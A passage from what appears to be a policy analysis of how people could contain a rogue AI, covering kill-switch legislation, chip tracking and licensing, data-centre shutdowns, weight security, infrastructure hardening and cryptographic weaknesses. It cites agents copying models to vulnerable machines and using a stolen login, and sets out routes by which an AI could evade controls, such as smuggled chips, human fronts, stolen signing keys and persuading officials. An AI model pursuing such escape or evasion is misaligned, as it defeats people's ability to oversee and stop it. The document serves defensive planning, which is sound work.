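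But the withdrawal stopped access to the models and left them intact. Anthropic kept the weights and could restore the service as soon as the controls ended. Cutting off customers also does not stop a developer from running copies internally, which is where a confined rogue AI would be. The order showed that the government had the authority to cut off access and that the company would cooperate, but it did not have to deal with copies on strangers' computers or with a model that resisted.

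### Objections to mandatory switches

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop an attack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the official standard and then stop trying to do better. He adds that the requirement could put American companies at a disadvantage because US law does not govern Chinese systems, and that a government could abuse the power.

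Thierer is right about speed, at least for orders that pass through several departments. His worry about a false baseline is also reasonable, because a company could meet the requirement with a switch that worked in a demonstration but failed against an AI with administrator access. Regular tests against a capable model would reduce that risk. But some companies may do less than the baseline today. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. Moran responds to fears about innovation by saying that AI should keep advancing and that people should keep the ability to control it.

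Bill Gates thinks it is premature to discuss a kill switch because no AI systems yet exist that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down" (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He would rather make monitoring mandatory. The known incidents support that priority, because OpenAI had much more trouble noticing its agents' behaviour than stopping them. But in Palisade's experiments, agents have already installed models on vulnerable computers. Waiting until a shutdown fails would be risky, since the switch has to be ready before then.

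Companies that use AI worry more about losing it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt their work overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security said smaller companies may suffer most because they are likely to depend on the same few models. The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, and 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

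The sponsors' bill partly addresses this objection, since the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and could have companies switch to a backup. Businesses would also need to prepare, and Guccione recommends that they list which important processes depend on which models and arrange a fallback for each. An earlier version of the same AI would be convenient but may have the same fault, so a different company's model or a manual procedure would be safer.

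### How much a switch removes

A kill switch cuts an AI off from compute and from the accounts and tools it reaches through its developer. If the AI is confined, the switch can take away all its resources. Stopping one agent can take minutes, and under OpenAI's rule the decision should take no more than an hour. The loss is mostly research, but it is much larger if staff have to stop every model because they cannot tell which copies are involved.

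Once copies are running elsewhere, the developer's switch removes only its own share of them. Suppose a fraction s of the AI's resources is on the developer's machines, and the rest continues to double every T days. After the shutdown, the AI needs

T × log₂(1 / (1 − s))

days to return to its former size. If the developer controls 90% of the resources and they double weekly, the AI recovers in a little over three weeks. If the developer controls 99%, recovery takes between six and seven weeks. That time could be very useful for finding the other copies, but the switch can't find them. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point made the same point to ITPro: AI runs on phones, laptops and many kinds of network, and people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down.

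Open-weight models are the hardest case because no one can recall downloaded copies. The AI Kill Switch Act also might not cover many of those who run them. If 100 companies each earned $20 million a year from hosting the same open-weight model, none would reach the $500 million threshold, even though the model would bring in $2 billion in total. The bill would require the department to consider how developers make weights available when it updates the definitions, so the department could extend coverage to more hosts.

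The obstacle to shutting down an entrenched AI is the harm to people who depend on it, so working backups matter more than a better switch. If a hospital can run without the AI for a week, officials can justify shutting it down on a much weaker suspicion.

A successful shutdown only contains the AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which investigators would need in order to find out what went wrong. OpenAI likewise quarantined the weights of its research model after the July breach. But the stored weights would need protection from theft for as long as they existed.

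## Can control of chips and data centres deny an AI computing power?

A developer's off switch works only on the machines that the developer runs. Controls on chips could reach copies of an AI on anyone's machines, because although an AI can copy its weights in a few hours, it cannot copy the chips it needs to run them.

### Few makers and large sites

Two companies supply most of the hardware. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's capacity for running AI agents and Google's TPU v7 about 14%, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Blackwell's share of peak computing power was lower, at 50%.

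Nearly all advanced AI chips also pass through Taiwan for packaging, one of the last steps in making them, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The United States has acquired 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

Most of these chips end up in large buildings that are hard to hide. A million H100-equivalents, at 1.1 kilowatts each, draw about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces, and a site that size needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

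This gives the US government a lot of leverage, but not enough to act alone. Suppose an AI had spread evenly across the world's chips, and the US, which has about three quarters of the total, removed every copy on its territory. If the AI's resources doubled weekly, it would regain its former size in two weeks.

### How ready the tools are

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures for restricting dangerous AI and grades how ready the technology for each one is. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Fifteen measures are graded "high", meaning that no technological hurdle remains. Twelve are "medium", meaning that real-world use would take significant effort. Eight are "low", meaning that they lack even a working prototype and that important details are still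 undefined.

| Readiness | Chips and data centres | Models |
|---|---|---|
| High | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres; restricting use at the data centre; shutting down chip factories | Giving access only to selected users; limiting open-weight releases |
| Medium | Moving chips into registered data centres; controlling chipmaking equipment; making chips that can run AI but not train it efficiently | Securing model weights |
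| Low | Location checks built into chips; limits enforced by chips or software; monitoring consumer devices | Models that run only on particular hardware |

Measures that rely on people at the site tend to rank higher than those that would work remotely. The grades cover only technology, so shutting down the world's chip factories ranks high, even if governments are unlikely to agree to it, because satellites and electricity meters could confirm the shutdown. Barnett and colleagues call their July 2025 assessments preliminary, and made them before Nvidia's chip-tracking software became generally available.

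### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how countries could keep track of one another's chips. A domestic register could work the same way:

1. The factory records each chip's identity, and each seller adds the new owner and address.
2. Inspectors visit the data centre and compare its chips with the register.
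3. Cameras and repeat visits show whether any chips leave.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of a site's chips are missing, trying to locate 300 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately if owners allowed them. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. These data centres could be small, since many sites can increasingly work together on one training run.

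Remote location checks could replace some visits. GPS is unsuitable because people can fake its signals, which also often fail to get through a data centre's walls. Liberal.gr's *Μπορεί η «επαλήθευση τοποθεσίας» να σταματήσει το λαθρεμπόριο στα τσιπ Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης;* explains the alternative, which uses response times. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so

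maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

A reply after 4 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 400 km of the server, and replies to several servers narrow the area further. A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away but cannot seem nearer than it is. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracts it can have a different machine answer from the approved location.

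The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). That is enough to tell which region a chip is in but not which building.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is stronger for a rogue AI, which could hack or rent a chip without moving it, so location checks would come back normal. Hoefer also argues that smugglers could route the signals through other machines, but this would add delay and make the chip look farther away.

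A register would still be useful in an emergency, because the authorities could look up which buildings have enough chips to matter and whom to call.

### Licences that lapse and slow links

Chipmakers could also build chips that run only with a valid licence, a file signed by a regulator or the manufacturer. The chip would check the signature and count down to the expiry date, then slow down or stop unless a new licence arrived. An AI that had seized such chips would lose full use of them when the licences expired, even if nobody had found the chips.

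Shorter licences would allow a rogue AI much less growth. An AI that doubled its resources weekly could grow nearly 20-fold during a 30-day licence but only twofold during a seven-day one. But with short licences, a fault at the licensing office would soon stop hospitals' and companies' chips too. The office's signing key would also be an obvious target, because an AI that had it could renew its own licences. If the AI also disabled the office, everyone else's licences would lapse.

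Hardware that enforces such rules is still at the "low" stage in MIRI's catalogue. One proposed design places a secure processor next to the AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Even without that step, new hardware would soon provide most of the world's computing power, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, if every chip sold from a certain date had the mechanism, those chips would provide 70% of capacity after one year and 91% after two. But the old chips would still exist, and the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 would be more than enough for a rogue AI.

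Limits on the links between chips are closer to being ready. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips used to answer questions mostly send text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow connection to the outside.

Suppose such a group produces 100,000 tokens a second, or about 3 megabits of text, and its outside connection carries 10 megabits a second. Users would notice little difference. But a full training update for a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights) is about 2 terabytes and would take more than 18 days to send, and training needs thousands of updates. The slow connection would also delay anyone trying to steal the weights.

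Better methods of training across distant sites could reduce this traffic, and Scher and Thiergart regard these methods as one of the main difficulties for verification. The limit also would not stop an AI from running inside each group. It would mainly prevent a rogue AI from combining many groups to train a more capable successor.

A US export rule drafted in March 2026 used a similar idea. The draft allowed some small shipments without a licence if the manufacturer monitored the chips and disabled the links needed to form a cluster, according to Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*.

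### Cutting a site's power

Cutting power to a data centre requires no new technology. Barnett and colleagues think an AI that runs only in data centres would be relatively straightforward to shut down. The electricity company can disconnect a site in minutes, but batteries and generators usually take over, so someone also has to shut those off.

Staff who know which hall the AI is using can cut power to that hall and spare the rest of the building. Otherwise they have to shut down the whole site, and every customer there loses service. The AI's weights remain on the disks after the power is cut, so the site needs guards until investigators have removed or secured them.

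### Laws and products in late 2026

The US rules closest to these proposals aim to keep advanced chips out of China. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills, none of them yet law, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
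- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as good as Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

The Chip Security Act's tracking requirement may prove weak. As drafted, the bill would accept inspections, signals from the chips or statements by the companies themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

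On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. A program on each server collects data and sends it to Nvidia, and newer chips can also prove their identity cryptographically, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

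Nvidia gave no start date. The software covers about 100,000 chips, and even if each were as powerful as three H100s, together they would make up less than 2% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. The software can only read data, so it could help people find a chip but not switch one off.

Smugglers get many chips past the existing controls. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Liberal.gr, citing Bloomberg, reports that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At the same price per chip, about $37,500, the $3.2 billion gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures would correspond to about 85,000 chips.

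In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

A leak of 85,000 chips is about half a per cent of the world's total. It might make little difference in a race between countries, but it would be a huge gain for a rogue AI that started with 1,000 chips. The AI could buy from the same smugglers, who wouldn't need to know their customer was an AI.

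The US Senate has passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected because of their reports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Although the bill targets Chinese smuggling networks, it would also make people hired by a rogue AI more likely to report their employer.

### Checking who rents the chips

A chip register can't stop an AI from renting chips legally. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms require strict identity checks or proof that a customer is human. A cloud company could check who is legally responsible for an account and who pays for it, then check again when the account starts using many more chips.

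In the earlier example, a new copy of a rogue AI costs $15,000 to set up and the population grows by 6.7% a day. If each new copy also needed a human front who charged $15,000, growth would fall to 3.3% a day under the growth formula. Defenders could then shrink the population by removing 4% of the copies a day instead of 7%.

But if one person could rent chips for 100 copies, the extra cost would be only $150 per copy and growth would barely change. Providers would therefore need to combine identity checks with a limit on how much a new customer can rent. The checks also fail if the AI uses a real customer's stolen login, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, so providers would have to watch for sudden changes in how established customers use their accounts.

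US law has begun to regulate the renting of computing power, again because of China. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026 is a first step towards stopping Chinese firms from using foreign clusters that could train advanced models. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give the department more tools for this, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Cloud companies must know who their customers are to comply, and they could use the same records to look for a rogue AI, although a check for Chinese ownership would not catch an AI with a helper in the United States.

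### Keeping the weights in one place

An AI that can't copy its weights out of its developer's data centre can't run itself elsewhere, even if there are plenty of chips to rent. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep the weights inside a highly secure data centre and monitor that site closely. A developer could limit outgoing data and also encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can unlock them.

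Part of the technology exists. Nvidia's chips support trusted execution environments, protected areas that can run only approved code, although Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state. Unlike most thieves, a rogue AI that works as an engineer inside the company may be allowed to change the systems that guard its weights. The developer would need to keep that work away from the AI or have people approve each change.

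Securing model weights is attractive because it burdens the developer more than the public. But it cannot stop an AI from using another developer's model, as Palisade Research's agents did when they installed Qwen. A rogue AI that did this would gain helpers rather than copies of itself, and those helpers might be weaker or less cooperative.

### Falling costs

The main objection to chip controls is that AI keeps needing less computing to do the same work. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years. If the authorities cut an AI's computing power by a share s and the cost of its work falls by a factor g each year, the fall offsets the cut after

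t = log(1 / (1 − s)) / log(g) years

If the computing power needed for a given task falls 13-fold each year, that fall would offset a 99% cut in an AI's computing power after log(100) / log(13), or about 1.8 years, and a 90% cut after about 11 months.

The rate varies widely and falls as a level of performance gets older. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites separate estimates for two mathematics benchmarks, MATH 500 and AIME 2024.

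| What is becoming cheaper | Fall per year | Time to offset a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
| A newly reached level of performance | 75-fold | 1.1 years |
| MATH 500 | 24.5-fold | 1.4 years |
| Average of Roodman and Bye's benchmarks | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| A level of performance reached two years ago | 4.7-fold | 3.0 years |
| AIME 2024 | 3.23-fold | 3.9 years |

These figures are only a rough guide because they measure prices. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up, and the price cut that follows does not reduce the computing an AI needs. Some of the fall also comes from better chips, which the controls would keep from the AI. If hardware accounts for a factor of 1.5 a year, the remaining fall is about 8.7-fold a year, and offsetting a 99% cut in computing takes 2.1 years. Benchmarks also leave out much of what long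 tasks require, such as retries and checking. If the controls limited everyone's computing, researchers would have less for experiments and might be slower to find ways of saving it.

A comparison between countries gives some support to the 13-fold figure. According to an Institute for Progress analysis described by Heffernan (2026) in *United States vs China*, the US has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, which by itself should give it a lead of about 13 months. The 13-fold rate implies the same lead. But the actual lead is only about 6.5 months, and the institute attributes the difference to Chinese developers training their models on the outputs of American ones. A rogue AI that could learn from stronger models might also catch up in about half the time.

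More efficient computing also helps defenders, so it does not necessarily change the ratio of their resources to the AI's. The danger is that an AI can do more with the few chips it has left. If it needs 100,000 chips to cause lasting damage today, a 100-fold gain in efficiency would reduce that to 1,000.

The objection is therefore strong against relying on chip controls for decades but much weaker against using them in an emergency. During a crisis, preventing an AI from getting new chips matters far more, because an AI that doubled its chips every week would make up for a 99% cut in less than seven weeks, long before falling costs did so.

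### Home computers and open-weight models

Home computers are much harder to control than data centres. The best open-weight models that can run on a single consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Larger open-weight models may be closer. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that most leading Chinese developers release their best models openly, and that China's best models are about six and a half months behind America's.

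General benchmarks may overstate the open models' ability at the tasks a rogue AI needs most. Heffernan describes a joint US and UK assessment which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was significantly worse at hacking than the latest American models.

Home computers also have physical limits. The best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, while a top gaming card has around 32 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold only a much smaller one. Home internet connections are too slow for many of these machines to run one large model together efficiently. If an AI took over 1% of 100 million gaming computers, it could run a weak model on each of a million machines, but it could not easily use them to train a successor.

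Those workers could still run scams or attack other computers, and finding them all would be extremely hard. An AI could also store its full weights on an ordinary disk and start running again once the controls ended.

Barnett and colleagues put consumer monitoring in the "low" category. One of their plans is a halt that begins only after AI has done substantial harm. They hope to exempt personal computers from this halt, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous uses of AI need very little computing power. Limiting future open-weight releases is technically easy, but it would deprive researchers and small companies of useful tools and would not recall the models people already have. Those older models would at least become less dangerous relative to the defenders' newer ones.

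### Where control would help

All of these measures affect compute, but they differ greatly in how much they remove, how quickly and in which situation.

| Measure, once in place | Effect on the AI's computing power | Speed | Most useful against | Main cost to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register and inspections | None directly; shows where to act | Days to weeks | An AI in any large data centre | Owners give up some secrecy |
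| Lapsing licences | Removes licensed chips | Up to one licence period | A spread AI | Honest users lose chips if renewal fails |
| Slow links | Hinders training, not running | Immediate | An AI that wants a stronger successor | Some legitimate training becomes impossible |
| Cutting a site's power | Removes every chip there | Minutes to hours | A confined AI | Other services at the site stop |
| Customer checks | Slows growth | Hours to days per account | A spread AI that rents chips | Customers must prove who they are |
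| Weight security | Prevents copies elsewhere | Immediate | A confined AI | Slower work for the developer |

Securing a confined AI's weights and cutting its power could together give people an overwhelming advantage over it, if they noticed the danger in time. Neither measure depends on new kinds of chips.

If an AI has spread copies of itself widely, even very thorough control would leave a lot of computing power it could try to use. If governments controlled 99% of the world's AI computing power, the other 1% would still be about 160,000 H100-equivalents, which could run more than two million human-equivalent workers by Epoch AI's ratio. The AI would have to find those chips and take them from their owners, so it would probably get only a fraction of them. Customer checks and lapsing licences would help most against such an AI, since they work without anyone having to find each copy. Governments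 would need to cooperate to apply them worldwide, perhaps through a treaty.

An entrenched AI's chips are in a small number of known data centres, and the authorities could cut the power to all of them within hours. They would first need to know which hospitals, banks and power companies could keep working without those data centres.

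## Can critical infrastructure, money and essential supplies be kept out of an AI's reach?

A rogue AI might use power stations, waterworks, phone networks, banks and factories, and people can't manage without them. Protecting them therefore improves both sides of the resource ratio, because the AI gains less and people keep more.

Suppose people have 100 units of usable resources and an AI has 5, a lead of 20 to 1. If people lose 40 units in an attack on a country's infrastructure and the AI gains 10, the lead falls to 60 to 15, or 4 to 1. If protection prevents three quarters of both the loss and the gain, the lead falls only to 90 to 7.5, or 12 to 1. Preventing three quarters of the loss alone would leave the lead at 6 to 1, and preventing three quarters of the gain alone would leave it at 8 to 1.

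An attack can add to an AI's resources or reduce humanity's, and which effect matters more depends on the system. Robbing a bank gives the AI money it can spend, while disabling a waterworks gives it almost nothing it can use but takes millions of people away from the search for the AI because they have to find water.

### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, an article summarising their 2025 paper for the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that defenders can protect such systems without outthinking a superintelligent AI. Like Gruetzemacher, they would rely on limits that apply to any intelligence, with candidates from computation, information theory and the physical world. They call this a hypothesis and do not promise a perfect defence.

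Access can be limited physically. If an optical fibre has a transmitter only at a power station's end and a receiver only at the other, the station can send out its readings, but nobody can send a command back along that fibre, so an attacker would need another way in.

Limits on computation are weaker, because they hold only if nobody finds a shortcut, such as a flaw in the encryption's mathematics that lets an attacker avoid trying every key. Trying every 128-bit key would take the world's roughly 16 million H100-equivalents about 670 million years, even if each could test 10¹⁵ keys a second, which is far more than a real chip could manage.

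Information theory gives a stronger guarantee. Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. As they assume more and more powers for AIvan, Alice and Bob add defences. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray radio signals and adopt newer encryption. Finally they use a one-time pad, a string of truly random letters as long as the message, which they combine with it letter by letter and never use again. For every possible message m and every coded text c,

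P(m | c) = P(m)

so seeing the coded text does not change the odds of any message. The same five coded letters could stand for CLOSE or START, depending on the pad, and every pad is equally likely. No amount of thinking can tell them apart.

Somebody has to deliver the pad by hand. The pad also hides an order without proving who sent it, so a power station would need a list of random one-use codes as well. If each code has 12 digits and the station locks after three wrong entries, an AI that guesses has three chances in a trillion of getting a code right. This system would be too slow for everyday internet traffic but workable for rare orders, such as restarting a turbine.

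Critics reply that people are bad at judging what is impossible. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) describes their analogy of a chimp who feels safe from humans up a tree because he cannot foresee ladders or helicopters. The analogy is a fair warning about untested beliefs, but the chimp's belief is not based on a law of physics. An AI would still need energy and the equipment to collect it, as *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out.

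The greater danger is that real equipment is less secure than the ideal. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, spread on USB sticks to an Iranian uranium plant whose control computers had no internet connection, and damaged its centrifuges. It replayed normal readings to the operators while the centrifuges were failing. A separate gauge that software could not alter might have revealed the problem, so hardened sites need independent monitoring as well as barriers to intrusion.

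### Persuading the people with the keys

An AI that can't break a code or a lock can try to persuade someone who has the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept this but think having to rely on persuasion puts the AI at a disadvantage, because the attempt may fail and the person may raise the alarm. They suggest requiring several people to approve an action, or splitting a secret so that no one person holds all of it.

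Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one official, and half of those who refuse report the approach. If one official can act alone, the AI succeeds 20% of the time and the official reports it 40% of the time. If three must agree, and the AI gives up at the first refusal, it succeeds 0.8% of the time and an official reports it almost 50% of the time. Requiring three officials therefore makes discovery 62 times as likely as success, rather than twice as likely.

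These numbers hold only if the three officials decide independently. A forged order from a minister might fool all of them at once, which would bring the AI's chances back towards 20%. Officials could reduce that risk by confirming ministers' orders face to face. We also don't know how persuasive a superintelligent AI would be. In informal experiments from 2002 onwards, Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, and won some games and lost others.

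### Manual controls and robots that need permission

Gruetzemacher gives two examples of rules that could keep recovery possible after an AI has escaped control:

- Every large power system keeps a physical shutdown that people control and that a cyberattack alone cannot bypass. Restarting it takes two people who prove their identity on the spot.
- Every autonomous robot needs regular cryptographic permission from a system that people control. The robot's hardware or firmware (its built-in software) enforces this, so that ordinary software cannot override it.

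The first rule keeps open the option of a deliberate shutdown. It also means that an AI can't undo one remotely.

The second works like the lapsing licences for chips. If robots renew their permission once a day at random times, half of those an AI seizes stop within 12 hours and the rest within 24, even if nobody knows where they are. But if the permission service fails, robots the AI hasn't seized also stop. Gruetzemacher wants safety mechanisms to disconnect by default when somebody tampers with them, which is sensible for a warehouse robot but could kill a patient during robotic surgery. Robots doing such dangerous work would need to finish the task or hand it to a person before disconnecting.

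Permission checks would do little against an AI that operates the robots as part of its job, because it would have genuine permission. They also wouldn't cover robots that a factory built without the check.

### Proofs for software and chips

Most infrastructure runs on ordinary software, and AI has become very good at finding flaws in it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) concludes that the standard defences are no longer enough and that developers need to prove their code free of bugs.

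They worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, and had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are pieces of code that many programs share. Developers usually test a library by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs, a method called fuzzing, but they can't try every possible input. One flaw in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Claude turned existing tests into precise mathematical statements and proved, for 239 entry points into the libraries, that the code would not crash under stated conditions. When Claude found a bug, it could repair the code and write a proof for the new version.

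*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines. That is about 1.5 million lines per library, far too many for anyone to read. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a small, separate program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. People could therefore use proofs from an AI they suspect of being rogue, provided that they check for themselves what each proof establishes.

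Proof checkers can have bugs too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that programmers have guarded against this by writing the core of Lean, a popular checker, in several languages, since a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

A more serious limitation is the narrow scope of the proofs, which guarantee only the stated properties for the stated inputs and assumptions. Claude's proofs apply to simple programs for one family of processors, RISC-V, in a model of the Linux operating system. A power company's control room runs much more software than that. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used code of under 200,000 lines and using quicker methods for the rest.

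Chips can block some software flaws without a proof for every program. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, replaces ordinary memory addresses with "capabilities", which include the limits of the memory a program may use and cannot be forged by software. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes machine-checked proofs of the design's security. The researchers wanted these proofs early because a flaw in the design would probably be impossible to fix in finished chips. A version for small embedded chips blocks more than two thirds of memory vulnerabilities, according to lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025).

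But a single mistake in the hardware's own software can undo such protection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used AI to find a flaw in Caliptra, a root of trust (the part of a chip that checks firmware before running it), that could have let it run unchecked firmware. If an AI could replace a robot's firmware in this way, it could remove the permission check that the firmware enforces.

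The same research suggests that defenders have an advantage in finding bugs. Claude Mythos 5 rediscovered 11 of 21 known bugs by reviewing the source code, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to follow. A program's developers know its rules better than an intruder does, so their AI should find more bugs. This advantage may shrink as models improve, since the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 without being told the rules. These scores probably overstate the models' skill, because the models remembered some of the older bugs from their training.

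### Weaknesses in cryptography

Mathematical defences can also turn out to be weaker than expected. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaw is in the underlying mathematics and has always been there. According to the companies' joint statement, it poses no immediate threat to the public and does not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers as well.

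No software patch can correct the mathematics, so organisations have to replace the affected methods. The two companies plan to finish replacing them in their own systems in the first half of 2027, but others will take longer. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that an executive order moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency urges large organisations to finish by 2035. An earlier switch between encryption standards, from Triple DES to AES, took 23 years, according to a NIST figure that the security company Qryptonic (2025) cites.

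Web traffic is moving to post-quantum encryption faster than machines are. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* reports that the network company Cloudflare found 73% of the human traffic it received already had this encryption. Machines are harder to change. The National Security Agency (NSA), which secures the most sensitive US government systems, warned on 2 December that owners may find it difficult or impossible to update firmware signatures and roots of trust after buying equipment. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* says the agency told owners to plan to replace hardware where necessary. If a robot could only check permissions with a broken method, an AI could forge those permissions for as long as the robot lasted.

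The NSA also wants owners to isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

The replacements may eventually be broken too. In separate research, Anthropic's AI found a new approach to the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, and the company is now somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. Free Press Journal reports that experts told Fortune a practical attack is still very far away. One recommended combining several methods, so that an attacker would have to break all of them. Equipment that lets its owner swap one method for another would also limit the damage from the next discovery.

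These findings weaken the part of Vermeer and Heitzenrater's argument that depends on limits to computation, but they don't affect one-way fibres or one-time pads. OpenAI and Anthropic warned the government, but a rogue AI that found such a weakness first could keep it secret and use it for years while everyone else relied on the old method.

### When repairs cause outages

On 17 November 2026 an internal NSA network that carries classified information went offline. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the outage on patches for a flaw that AI had helped find the month before in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Some systems did not come back online as expected after the update, and some failed to transfer their work to other systems, according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026). The agency said its mission-critical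 functions kept working.

Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration also had outages that month. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a connection or a cyberattack. The outages are therefore weak evidence about the effects of AI, but they show how much damage a fault in one organisation can do. The fault at the aviation agency stopped flights across the country for more than four hours.

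Delaying patches isn't safe either. Google found that hackers use AI to study security patches and work out which flaws they fix, so a published patch can help attackers break into systems that don't have it yet. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, thinks AI is still better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them.

Whether to test a patch before installing it depends on how much damage an intruder could do in the meantime. Suppose a week of testing cuts the chance of a $1 million outage from 2% to 0.5%, saving $15,000 on average. If there is a 0.1% chance of a break-in each day and a break-in costs $10 million, waiting a week costs about $70,000 on average, so it is better to install the patch immediately. If a break-in costs only $1 million, waiting costs about $7,000 and testing is worthwhile.

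An operator could patch a few machines first and keep the rest ready to take over if those fail. Handovers have failed at the NSA, which is a good reason to rehearse them.

### Money and hired work

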